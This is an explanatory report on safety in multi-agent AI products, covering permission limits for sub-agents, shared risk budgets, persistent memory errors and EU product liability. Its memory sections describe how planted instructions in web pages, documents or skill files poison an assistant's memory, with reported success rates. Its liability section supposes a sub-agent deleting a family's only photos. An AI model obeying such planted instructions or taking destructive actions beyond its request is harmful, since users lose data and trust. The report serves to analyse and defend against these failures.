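One remedy is to give a sub-agent only the authority that its parent has and its task requires. Security engineers have long applied this idea, called least privilege, to ordinary programs.

Cai and colleagues propose a central registry to limit what sub-agents can do. When a parent creates a child, the registry records the tools that the child's role needs. It then checks every action the child tries to take, and nobody can add tools to the list later. The parent can't grant a tool it doesn't have. The registry also blocks one sub-agent from stopping another unless their shared parent agrees.

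For memory, the researchers would divide the parent's context into labelled parts and copy to the child only the parts its role permits. A shared log would record later corrections, and each child would check the log before acting on anything it inherited.

These defences have costs:

- **Flexibility:** someone has to work out in advance what each role needs. A sub-agent that discovers it needs another tool has to stop, and its parent has to create a new one.
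- **Labelling:** the memory filter works only if the labels are right, a problem Cai and colleagues leave to future work. A harmless-looking paragraph from a hostile page could easily get the wrong label.
- **Detection:** the log can't help until someone notices the malicious instruction and withdraws it.

The researchers argue from their model that the registry, filter and log would have stopped their attacks, but they don't report building or testing these defenses.

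Products already offer simpler versions of least privilege. Claude Code, for example, lets users restrict a sub-agent's tools. But a sub-agent without editing tools can still change files if it can run commands.

Claude Code also has a setting for how freely a sub-agent may act without asking the user. However, if the main conversation is in auto mode, Claude Code ignores this setting and runs the sub-agent in auto mode too. Auto mode is now the default in terminal sessions, so choosing a stricter setting for one sub-agent will often have no effect. In OpenAI's multi-agent mode, every agent gets all the tools in the request.

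It isn't always safer for a sub-agent to have less authority than its parent. In some Claude Code sessions, Claude reads web pages through a special sub-agent, and the main agent has no tool for opening them. Users can also connect a sub-agent to an outside service that the main agent can't reach. Cai and colleagues' registry would stop the main agent from creating these sub-agents, because they have tools that it lacks. But it makes sense to keep web pages away from the agent that can open the homeowner's email. A better rule would let the user or the company, but not the parent, grant a sub-agent extra tools.

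### Separating requests from permissions

Least authority works only if something outside the model enforces it. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a research system that separates what a model can ask for from what it may do. (This is Yingqi Zhang of Tsinghua University, not the author of the survey on training orchestrators.)

In many agent systems, a model can use any tool on its list, but in Agent libOS it can only request to use them. Before each action, the software checks that the agent has permission for that resource, that the task allows the action, that a policy or a person approves it, and that enough of the computing budget remains. The request must pass every check, so a person's approval can't make up for a missing permission. When an agent creates a sub-agent, it can pass on its own permissions or narrower ones, but not broader ones.

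The software separately checks where information goes. Suppose the mortgage statement is labelled sensitive. The label stays attached when one agent passes the text to another, so an agent can't get round the restriction by giving the document to a sub-agent. If the homeowner has approved a mortgage broker as a possible recipient, the software can ask for permission to send that broker one specific document once. It would refuse to send the statement to the unknown address on the shop's page.

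Zhang tested the system on 33 tasks in which a script, rather than a model, chose the actions. None of the 119 actions that took effect was unauthorised. With the rule on narrowing sub-agents' permissions switched off, one of 120 was unauthorised. So the rule prevented one unauthorised action in the test, but a single case can't show how much it would help in practice. A simpler system that asked for confirmation before using tools allowed 20 unauthorised actions out of 64.

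Zhang also ran four workflows with a real model, three times each. Some of the material contained planted instructions. All twelve runs were safe and successful, but this is a small sample. If the true failure rate were 10% per run, twelve successes in a row would still happen about 28% of the time.

Agent libOS requires a lot of preparation, because someone has to define permissions, label information and decide which recipients to trust. The labelling is also deliberately cautious, so a harmless message that an agent writes after reading the mortgage statement may still carry the sensitive label and need approval. Frequent requests for approval can make people careless, as Anthropic's study of auto mode suggested. Zhang didn't measure how much the checks slow the system down.

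The system may not stop prompt injection. The hidden text could still change a sub-agent's plan, but the software would check any action that followed. An agent with permission to run arbitrary programs could also bypass some of the finer restrictions.

Claude Code has a more limited version of this separation. Users can attach a script, called a hook, that checks a command before it runs. In one of Anthropic's examples, a sub-agent can read a database, but the hook blocks any command it recognises as one that would change the data. It does so even if a web page has led the sub-agent to think the change is necessary.

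### One risk budget for the whole tree

Even when each agent's risk is limited, many agents together can pose a large total risk. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes one risk budget for the whole tree of agents. Agents can create as many sub-agents as their computing budget allows, provided these stay in a sandbox where they can't cause serious harm. Before an agent takes an irreversible step, such as sending an email or paying a deposit, a gate checks the step's risk against the shared budget. It deducts the risk if enough budget remains and blocks the step otherwise.

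Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th approved action causes serious harm, and let aᵢ be the amount the gate deducts for it. The gate has to ensure that

P(Hᵢ | everything known before the action) ≤ aᵢ

and that the deductions never add up to more than the budget δ:

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … ≤ δ

The guarantee is then

P(at least one action causes serious harm) ≤ δ

The proof relies on the fact that the chance of at least one event happening is at most the sum of the events' individual chances. The guarantee therefore holds for any number of sub-agents, even if copies of one model all make the same mistake.

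Suppose the budget is 0.05 and each email uses 0.01. The tree can send five emails, and the chance that any of them causes serious harm is at most 5%. If the risks are independent and each is exactly 1%, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The gate would block a sixth email even if the first five had caused no trouble.

If the system deducted 0.01 whenever an agent created a sub-agent, the tree could have only five sub-agents. Wang deducts it only when a sub-agent acts. The orchestrator could therefore have fourteen sub-agents draft an email to an installer and send only the best draft. Sending it would use 0.01 and leave 0.04. In a simulation of such choices, deducting only for actions raised the best number of candidates from five to fourteen and the average score, after a small penalty for each candidate, from 0.697 to 0.737. The simulation used random numbers to represent the candidates'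 quality, not language models.

The guarantee assumes that the sandbox prevents the harm in question, that nobody has tampered with the gate, and that each risk figure is still correct after the agents have chosen which action to request.

The last assumption can fail even if the figures are right on average. Suppose half of all possible emails carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk, so the average is 1%. If the agents mostly request the risky ones, five emails could carry a total risk of up to 10%, but the gate would deduct only 5%.

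More basically, nobody can reliably work out that an email has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. Wang takes such figures as given and warns that a trained monitor's score isn't enough by itself. The homeowner also can't override the budget by approving a request, because the approved request has to go through the gate again.

A company would need a much smaller budget than the example's 5% per run, at which the guarantee would allow about 50 in every 1,000 runs to cause serious harm. With a budget of 0.01%, the gate could approve five emails only if their combined risk was at most one in 10,000, which would be even harder to establish.

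Wang also calculates the risk when agents with authority keep granting it to their children. Suppose each such agent has an independent 0.5% chance of causing serious harm. If each grants authority to 0.6 children on average, the chance of harm somewhere in the tree is about 1.2%. At 1.4 children, it is about 52%. Reducing each agent's risk to 0.001% lowers the chance to 0.0025% at 0.6 children, but only to 51% at 1.4, because a tree that keeps growing eventually causes harm. Real trees stop growing at some point, so 51% isn't a forecast. Still, the calculation suggests that restricting how often children receive authority can matter more than making each agent safer.

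Wang's evidence is proofs and simulations, with no tests on real agents. Claude Code's documentation on sub-agents describes no shared risk budget. A product could start with a cruder limit that requires no probabilities, such as three emails and no payments for the whole tree unless the homeowner agrees. This limit wouldn't guarantee a particular level of risk, but the homeowner could understand it, and creating more sub-agents wouldn't raise it.

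## Memory that lasts between sessions

What a sub-agent inherits from its parent normally disappears when the run ends. Persistent memory keeps some of it, so a sentence one agent writes can influence agents the product creates months later. People don't have to explain the same things again, but a mistake in memory is harder to find and remove than a mistake in an answer.

### What products store

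Products keep four main kinds of memory. Saved facts are short notes such as "prefers quiet appliances". Summaries condense past chats. Project files hold instructions and notes for one piece of work. Skills are reusable procedures, such as the steps for getting a noise figure from a manufacturer's data sheet. Agents increasingly write skills for themselves, and research on this is very new. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviewed 124 papers, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026.

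Saving memories between sessions doesn't change the model's weights. Each step from saving a fact to using it can fail. According to *MemTrace* (2026), a system may never save an important fact, corrupt it in an update, delete it, fail to find it, or find it and still give the wrong answer.

The table compares three products and is based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and *How Claude remembers your project*, the last of which covers Claude Code. Cowork is Anthropic's product for handing Claude longer tasks.

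| | ChatGPT | Claude chat and Cowork | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Saved facts, and a summary that can draw on chats, files and connected apps | Short files, one per topic, with a separate memory for each project | Instructions from the user, and notes by Claude |
| Who writes it | The user and ChatGPT | The user and Claude | The user and Claude; sub-agents can keep their own notes |
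| Who reads it later | ChatGPT, in new chats | Claude, in new chats and in Cowork tasks in the cloud | The main agent, in new sessions on the same project and computer |
| Background rewriting | ChatGPT continually updates the summary | None in the current version; Claude saves topics during chats | None; Claude edits its notes during sessions |
| How to correct it | Edit the summary or the saved fact, or tell ChatGPT | Edit or delete the topic, or tell Claude | Edit or delete the file |
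| If the original chat is deleted | A separate saved fact stays | The entry stays | The notes stay |

ChatGPT's memory is the hardest of the three to inspect completely. The summary shown to users may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. The sources listed under a reply can show which chat or email contributed to it, but the list may be incomplete. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a fact less often but doesn't delete its source. To remove a fact, users must delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and any copies in the summary, files or connected apps. OpenAI has warned since an early announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, that deleting a chat doesn't erase the memories made from it.

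Claude's older memory system, which some Enterprise customers still have, handles deletion better than the new one. It rewrites a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours and drops anything that came from a deleted chat. The new system is easier to read and updates faster, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation has the new date. But a user who deletes a chat has to find and delete the related memory entries separately.

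Claude Code keeps its notes in plain text files. At the start of a session it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever is shorter, and Claude opens the detailed notes when it needs them. Sub-agents don't receive the main agent's notes unless they are forks, but a sub-agent can have its own memory folder. The community guide *Claude Code* describes a setting that stores this folder with the project's code. The whole team then shares the notes, so a false note saved by one colleague's sub-agent can affect everyone else's.

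Claude Code keeps its notes after it deletes the transcript of the session they came from, so a programmer who doubts an old note may be unable to reread the original conversation.

### What memory is good for

Memory's most obvious benefit is continuity. In Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user explains once how their team defines its metrics, and Claude applies the definitions to every later quarterly report. If Claude has stored the company's old name, the user can correct it in one file, and every later conversation will use the new name. Claude Code keeps notes on a programmer's corrections, which should stop Claude from repeating the same errors.

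Memory can also help agents get better at a type of task. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested this with three open models in simulations of household chores, online shopping and school science. The agents practised for ten rounds of 50 tasks each. After every round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agents on tasks they hadn't practised. The table shows average success after the tenth round. The average for agents without memory is calculated from the paper's nine separate results.

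| What the agent keeps between tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons it has drawn from past runs | 49.0% |
| Both records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Records, plus temporary lessons that it discards after each task | 59.9% |

Agents with any kind of memory did better on average than agents with none. However, agents that stored lessons did worse than agents that stored only the records, even when they stored the records too.

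### The life of a false entry

Suppose the heat-pump shopping service runs on Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running developers' agents on its servers. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that agents see a memory store as a folder of text files, which a session can read and change by default. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* adds that all agents in a session share one file system. Any sub-agent with the right file tools should therefore be able to write to the store.

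In April, a sub-agent has to find out how much heat the homeowner's house needs. It finds a survey and writes "6 kW at −10°C, according to the 2019 survey". But the homeowner built an extension in 2022, and the house now needs 8 kW.

By August the store is untidy, so the service uses a feature that Anthropic calls dreaming. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that Claude reads the store together with up to 100 past transcripts and writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing outdated entries. No transcript mentions the extension, so Claude has no reason to replace the 6 kW figure. As part of this routine rewrite, it shortens the note to "Heat demand: 6 kW at −10°C", which leaves out the source. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that memory systems often summarise, compress or filter text before they store it.

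In October the homeowner asks for quotes. The orchestrator reads the note, treats it as fact, and gives the figure to three new sub-agents. One picks a 7 kW pump, one works out the radiators, and one asks installers for prices. Their reports are consistent because all three started from the same wrong number. The sub-agents also save new notes, including "7 kW pump is suitable for this house".

### Why correcting the answer isn't enough

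Suppose the homeowner notices the problem and tells the orchestrator about the extension. The orchestrator redoes the calculation and recommends a bigger pump. The answer is now right, but the next session will start from whatever is in the store. If no agent edited the note, the store still contains the 6 kW figure. If an agent added a new note without deleting the old one, it contains both figures. Even if an agent replaced the old note, the store still lists the 7 kW pump as suitable.

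*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) separates two ways an error can affect later turns of a conversation. The model can write it to memory, or the wrong answer can change what the user asks next. Repairing the memory worked better than repairing only the questions, and repairing both removed nearly all the remaining errors. Some errors also stayed in memory without showing up in the model's replies, so good answers don't prove that the memory is free of errors.

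Errors in memory are also difficult for a model to diagnose. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted errors into the memory of an agent that works with text and images. Distorted facts raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 80% of the distorted facts were still in memory at the end of the dialogue. The distorted record was cited in 97% of the resulting wrong answers. When the agent was asked to find the fault but not told that its answer was wrong, it found nothing in two thirds of these cases. When it was told, it mostly attributed the error to how it had written the answer, because the record seemed to support that answer.

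The homeowner could run into the same problem. If they asked why the service had chosen a 7 kW pump, it could point to a note containing the exact number it had used. In the 247 failures caused by inserted errors, the agent identified the step where the error entered in 67% of cases and recovered the right answer in 62%. It had up to five attempts and knew how its answers had turned out, which an agent in ordinary use often won't know.

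To measure the problem, developers should track individual claims over time. *KEEPER* (2026) distinguishes between false claims that survive repeated rewriting, those that return after a correction, and those that disappear without being corrected. It also measures how many true facts survive, because a memory that deleted everything would contain no errors.

### Learning the wrong lesson

A false lesson can affect more customers than a false fact about one customer's house, because the agent may apply it to every task of the same kind. Suppose an agent concludes from a few successful searches that retailers' figures are reliable whenever the manufacturer gives none. It follows this rule in later searches, and the product stores records of them. If someone then deletes the rule, the agent may draw the same conclusion again when it next reviews its records, because they include many searches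 that relied on retailers' figures.

Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. In most of the six settings they checked, lessons were more likely to look harmful, by up to 55 percentage points, if they came from runs that had used a harmful-looking lesson. This evidence is suggestive but weak. The researchers counted a lesson as harmful if agents did at least five points worse on tasks where they used it, but a good lesson used mainly on hard tasks would also meet that test. They accept that their data can't show that one bad lesson caused another.

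The evidence that storing lessons lowers performance is stronger. In one comparison, agents wrote lessons for the task at hand, then either discarded them or saved them for later. Agents that discarded their lessons did better in all four settings. The gain was 3 percentage points for the Qwen model on household chores, but 28 points for the weaker Llama model, which succeeded 55% of the time when it discarded its lessons and 27% when it saved them.

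Results with ExpeL, an older method that also stores general lessons, depended just as much on the model. It raised Qwen's success rate on household chores from 70% to 88% but cut Llama's from 29% to 7%. So a company can't assume a memory system that works with one model will work with a cheaper one.

Memory can also make an agent worse as it gains experience. Llama agents that kept both records and lessons performed worse in later rounds, especially on the science tasks, where they ended up no better than agents with no memory. Ten rounds of practice in a simulation are weak evidence of how memory would work over a year with real users, whose needs and tools change.

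In a smaller experiment that tested skills directly, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills, one correct and one with a wrong rule, and a Qwen agent attempted 30 tasks. The agent succeeded on 40% with the correct skills, 23% with no skills and 20% with the wrong ones. The gap between wrong skills and no skills is about one task, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that correct skills help than that wrong ones hurt.

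As a collection of skills grows, agents may find it harder to pick the right one. Li also describes a test in which agents that frequently used skills did not necessarily benefit from them. Developers therefore have to compare results with and without a skill, not just count how often agents use it.

### Planted memories

Someone can also deliberately put a false entry into memory, which researchers call memory poisoning. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, which has to work in the session in which the agent reads the hostile page, a poisoned memory can take effect in a later session, when the page is gone and the user is asking about something else.

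In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could plant lasting false memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the route the planted instructions had used to send out users' conversations. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* is another early report of prompt injection that persisted in an agent's memory.

Newer models can still be tricked into storing false memories. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documents, web pages and code could get an assistant to store an invented fact about its user. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory up to 99.8% of the time, and Kimi K2.6 up to 95%. When the assistant later retrieved the memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

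An assistant has to retrieve a false memory before it can act on it, so these rates don't measure the risk to a user. Suppose an assistant stores a false memory 95% of the time, retrieves it in 20% of later sessions, and acts on it in 75% of those. The chance of harm in a given later session is 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.75, or about 14%. The chance of harm in at least one of ten later sessions is about 76%, if nobody deletes the memory and each session gives the attack a separate chance.

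*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of attack on two agents and found an average success rate of about 50%. Existing defences against prompt injection didn't solve the problem, as they may look for something harmful in the current session, when storing a false preference looks harmless. The agents also retrieved memories without checking where they came from. *MemoryDojo* (2026) therefore tests agents over a series of sessions, in which malicious content that enters in one can take effect in another.

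Stored procedures are a more valuable target for attackers than stored facts because agents follow these procedures as instructions. If a malicious web page changed the shopping service's skill for comparing prices, every later comparison could favour one shop. Li cites research showing that skill files can carry prompt injections into personal agents like OpenClaw, which tend to trust these files more than ordinary web pages.

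A single sub-agent that reads a hostile page and can write to shared memory can pass the page's content to every agent tree that later reads the entry. The sub-agent in the previous section couldn't do this directly, because its only tool opens one page, but the orchestrator could still save the false noise figure from the sub-agent's report.

### Which remedies work?

Recording the source of each entry would have helped the homeowner, since a note like "according to the 2019 survey" gives people and agents a reason to check. Managed Agents records a version for every change and attributes each agent's write to its session. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* advertises that developers can tell which agent and session a memory came from. But after dreaming, that session could be the one that tidied the store, not the one that read the survey. An agent that rewrites a claim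 therefore has to keep the source with it. None of these studies measures how much recording sources would reduce errors.

The date on a saved note is less useful than the source of its information. Claude Code records when Claude last wrote a note, so a programmer can see how current it is. But rewording an old note also gives it a new date, which makes the fact in it look more recent than it is.

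Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen new skills before agents could store them. Success on shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%, still well below the 56% achieved by agents that discarded their lessons. When the researchers gave the approved skills to those agents, their success fell to 44%, so a skill can pass a sensible review and still hurt performance.

Human approval might catch errors that a model can't, because only the homeowner knows about the extension. However, most people in Anthropic's test of auto mode approved a clearly dangerous command, and a line reading "Heat demand: 6 kW" looks far less dangerous. It would be better to ask about the few facts that an expensive decision depends on, and to show the source beside each. Developers can conveniently do this after dreaming, because it leaves the old store unchanged and they can review the new one before using it.

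Expiry has the best experimental support if discarding lessons after each task counts as expiry. Evidence for regular pruning is much weaker. Every two rounds, the AutoRefine method removed the lowest-scoring fifth of the skills that agents had used at least three times. It did better than ordinary stored lessons in one of six settings, equally well in one and worse in four, although it also differed from them in ways other than pruning. A fixed expiry date is a crude way to manage facts about a user. A three-month limit would have removed the 6 kW note before October, but also a correct note that the house has small radiators. The product could instead ask the homeowner to confirm old facts before relying on them for a purchase.

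Separate memory stores limit how far a mistake can spread. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, so a wrong fact about one project doesn't affect another. In Managed Agents, a developer can make a store read-only, and the file system then rejects changes to it. However, this setting applies to the whole session. To let the orchestrator write to memory but stop a sub-agent that reads web pages from doing so, a developer would have to withhold file tools from that sub-agent. With separate stores, users may also have to make the same correction several times. The benefit of separate stores is inferred from their design, as there are no measured error rates to support it.

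Restoring an earlier state is useful when a developer knows which entry is wrong. Managed Agents keeps old versions for at least 30 days, and keeps recent versions of current entries for longer. It has no restore command, so the developer has to retrieve the old text and write it back. In the homeowner's case this wouldn't be enough, because the figure was wrong from the start and the October sub-agents had based other notes on it. Returning the whole store to its March state would remove those notes, along with everything useful that agents had learned since.

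The developer could make a more precise repair if the service has kept its session records. Managed Agents logs each time an agent reads or writes a memory file, so the developer could find every session that read the 6 kW note, check what those sessions wrote afterwards, and correct only the entries that depended on the note. This would not correct any figure that an agent had sent elsewhere, such as the heat demand in the request to the installers.

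## Legal responsibility for what a sub-agent does

When a sub-agent destroys something its user can't replace, a court may have to decide who pays. Under new EU rules, the company that sells an AI assistant can be liable even if it took every care. But the rules cover only some kinds of harm, and the evidence may be in records the user can't read.

Suppose a family in Germany subscribes to a household assistant. The assistant's maker built it on another company's model and uses that company's multi-agent mode. In February 2027 the father asks the assistant to free up space in the family's cloud storage. The orchestrator creates a sub-agent for the job, and the sub-agent deletes a folder with eighteen years of photos. Nobody has a backup. The trace shows which sub-agent sent the command and when, but not why, because the model company has encrypted the sub-agent's instructions.

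### Whom the family can sue

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage that their defective products cause, and it counts software as a product. The directive's final text before publication, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), begins with recitals that explain how to read the rules. They confirm that cloud software counts as a product and that the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer.

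The sub-agent can't be liable, because only people and organisations can. The family could sue the assistant's maker. If a defect in the model made the assistant defective, they could also sue the model company, as the manufacturer of a component. When both companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either, and the companies then argue about their shares. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. This could help customers of xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, which are American or Chinese companies.

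The model company can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the assistant's design or its maker's instructions. It might argue that the maker should never have let a sub-agent delete files without confirmation. If the model company is OpenAI, the maker could reply that OpenAI's multi-agent mode automatically gave the sub-agent every tool. That reply would fail if the maker's own program had carried out the deletion.

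A company that makes both the model and the assistant can't shift the blame in this way. The family also doesn't have to show whether the orchestrator or the sub-agent made the mistake, because both are parts of one product. If the sub-agent had instead asked a storage company's agent to delete the folder, the family might have to work out which of two products had failed.

### When the new rules apply

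The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Under the original wording, neither the old directive nor the new one would have covered a product launched on 9 December.

If the assistant first went on sale in 2025, the old rules normally still apply. However, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification may bring a product under the new ones. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and if it also creates a hazard, changes one or raises the level of risk.

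An update that first let the assistant create sub-agents and delete files could well qualify. A routine switch to a newer model is harder to classify. A company that had planned for sub-agents from the start would have a better argument for staying under the old rules, because it had foreseen the change in its risk assessment.

The directive doesn't apply directly in member states (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). Each state must write the rules into its own law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no known public progress.

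Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although the responsible department expected to meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A family in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national rules in the meantime.

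In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI systems as products too. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027. A final report is expected late that year, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### What the photos are worth

The European Union's directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The photos qualify as data, and the directive's recitals give files deleted from a hard drive as an example. If a specialist can recover the folder for €900, the family can claim that amount. If they had a backup and could restore the photos for free, they might have no material loss to claim.

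If the photos cannot be recovered, most of the loss is sentimental. The directive requires compensation for that kind of loss only as far as national law allows, and Germany's draft followed the country's general civil-law principles, according to Freeman and colleagues. The family could therefore receive less for photos that are permanently lost than for photos a specialist can restore.

The mother may also have used some of the photos to advertise her business. The directive excludes data that someone uses for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately. This exclusion doesn't apply to physical property, so she could claim for a laptop that she used for both work and family life if the assistant had somehow damaged it.

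Several harms from earlier examples would fall outside the directive:

- An agent pays a non-refundable deposit that nobody approved. This is a purely financial loss.
- A sub-agent emails a mortgage statement to a stranger. This is a breach of privacy, which data protection law may cover.
- A shop loses business because its agents missed a bug. Only individuals can claim, so the shop can't.

Liability for a wrong recommendation is less clear. If the family bought a weak heat pump on the assistant's advice and their pipes froze, they would have suffered property damage. But the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, so the maker could argue that the software worked and only the information was wrong. A court would have to decide whether that distinction makes sense for a program whose main purpose is to produce information.

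People can still bring some of these claims under contract law or national negligence law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in ordinary liability rules, but it withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A family that installed an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on its own computer might therefore have no claim against the agent's developers, depending on how they supplied it.

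### What the family has to prove

The family must prove that the assistant was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The maker is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the sub-agent would do, because the recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm.

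The maker might instead try the development risk defence, which would require it to prove that the most advanced knowledge available at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. That would be difficult, because researchers and the companies have already described how sub-agents lose instructions and act on bad ones. Finland's draft law doesn't offer this defence.

A court must presume that the assistant was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered, if the product does not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes.

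If the father wrote "remove the duplicates" and the assistant deleted the only copies, it seems fairly clear that the assistant didn't do what he asked. If he wrote "free up space", the maker could argue that deleting a large folder was a reasonable reading of the request. The exact wording of his message therefore matters a great deal, and he at least has a copy of it.

A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the family shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the family doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

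The table shows how four possible explanations for the deletion would probably affect the case.

| What happened | Probable effect on the family's claim |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator told the sub-agent to clear the whole folder | Helps, because the assistant misread the request |
| A file in the folder contained a hidden instruction to delete everything | Helps if the assistant was too easy to trick; the attacker's part in it doesn't reduce the maker's liability |
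| A note in the assistant's memory wrongly stated that the photos had a backup | Helps, because the court can consider how a product changes as it learns |
| The father had told the assistant to delete the folder | Probably defeats the claim |

The family may never find out which of the first three happened, but they may not need to, since each one points to a fault in the assistant. They mainly need to rule out the fourth, which the father's messages could do. The missing instructions matter more to the two companies, because the maker needs to know what went wrong before it can recover money from the model company.

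### Who has to hand over the trace

Once the family has made its claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the defendant to present it in an easily understood form, which would help with a run of thousands of tool calls. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* explains that evidence under the German draft could include product monitoring data and documents the defendant must compile from information it already holds.

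The order covers only evidence that the defendant has. If only the model company can decrypt the sub-agent's instructions, the assistant's maker can't produce a readable copy. The family could sue the model company as well. In Germany, a court can also order companies outside the lawsuit to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman.

This power is limited because a company that isn't a defendant can refuse to reveal its trade secrets. If it refuses without a valid reason, it may face penalties, but the court can't presume from the refusal that the product was defective. The family therefore has more to gain from suing the model company than from asking it for help.

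German law also lets courts examine secrets without publishing them. A court can appoint an expert to assess what needs to stay confidential, and at first only the other side's lawyers see the evidence. A procedure like this could let a court see the sub-agent's instructions without revealing them to the model company's competitors.

If nobody kept a readable copy of the trace, the company can't disclose it. The family has three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A product might delete its traces long before those three years are up, as Claude Code does by default. A company that keeps no trace hasn't disobeyed a disclosure order, so the court can't presume a defect on that ground. But if the family establishes a presumption in another way, the company will have little evidence to rebut it with.

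The rules on evidence also differ between countries. According to Freeman and colleagues, Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order a company to create new documents, such as a timeline of what each agent did. Finland's draft covers only how a company presents evidence it already has, and rules out fines for companies that don't comply.

Experts disagreed about disclosure of evidence at a German parliamentary hearing in April 2026 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). The consumer federation wanted people to be able to demand evidence before they sue. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University, saw little practical need for this, because a company that expects a court order already has a reason to show its evidence early to deter a hopeless claim.

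Wagner's argument is convincing for large claims but weaker for a family with €900 at stake, who may not want to risk a lawsuit just to find out whether they have a case. The company would know this and could wait.

### Settings the customer chose

Suppose the father had turned off the assistant's requests for confirmation. The European Union's directive allows a court to reduce or reject a claim if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update.

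It would be hard to call the father negligent if the maker had turned confirmation off by default. The maker would have a better case if the father had ignored a clear warning and removed a protection from that folder. Even then, a court has to consider foreseeable misuse, and a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. A company that relies on confirmation requests should also expect some of its customers to approve them carelessly, as most of the testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code did.

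The directive also doesn't let the maker limit its liability to the family by contract, including in its terms of service.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, but doesn't provide compensation for harm. It gives most duties to providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and some to deployers, the organisations that use one under their own responsibility. A family using an assistant privately isn't a deployer.

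The Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, most of which are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Tidying a photo collection isn't a high-risk use, so the logging rules for high-risk systems don't require the assistant's maker to keep a trace.

If an employer used a similar assistant to choose between job applicants, the duties would apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. They apply to AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028 (Mondaq's *EU AI Act*).

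A high-risk system must record events automatically, and people must be able to oversee it and stop it. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. In the recruitment example, this requirement would give the assistant's maker grounds to ask the model company for readable records of what the sub-agents did. The six-month minimum is much shorter than the three-year period in which an injured person can sue under the Product Liability Directive.

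The closest official guidance on sub-agents is in draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. According to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), they aren't strictly binding but will influence how regulators classify systems. Mondaq explains that the draft treats linked AI systems as a single system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. This includes agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. An employer therefore couldn't avoid the rules by having one sub-agent read job applications, another score them and a third rank the scores.

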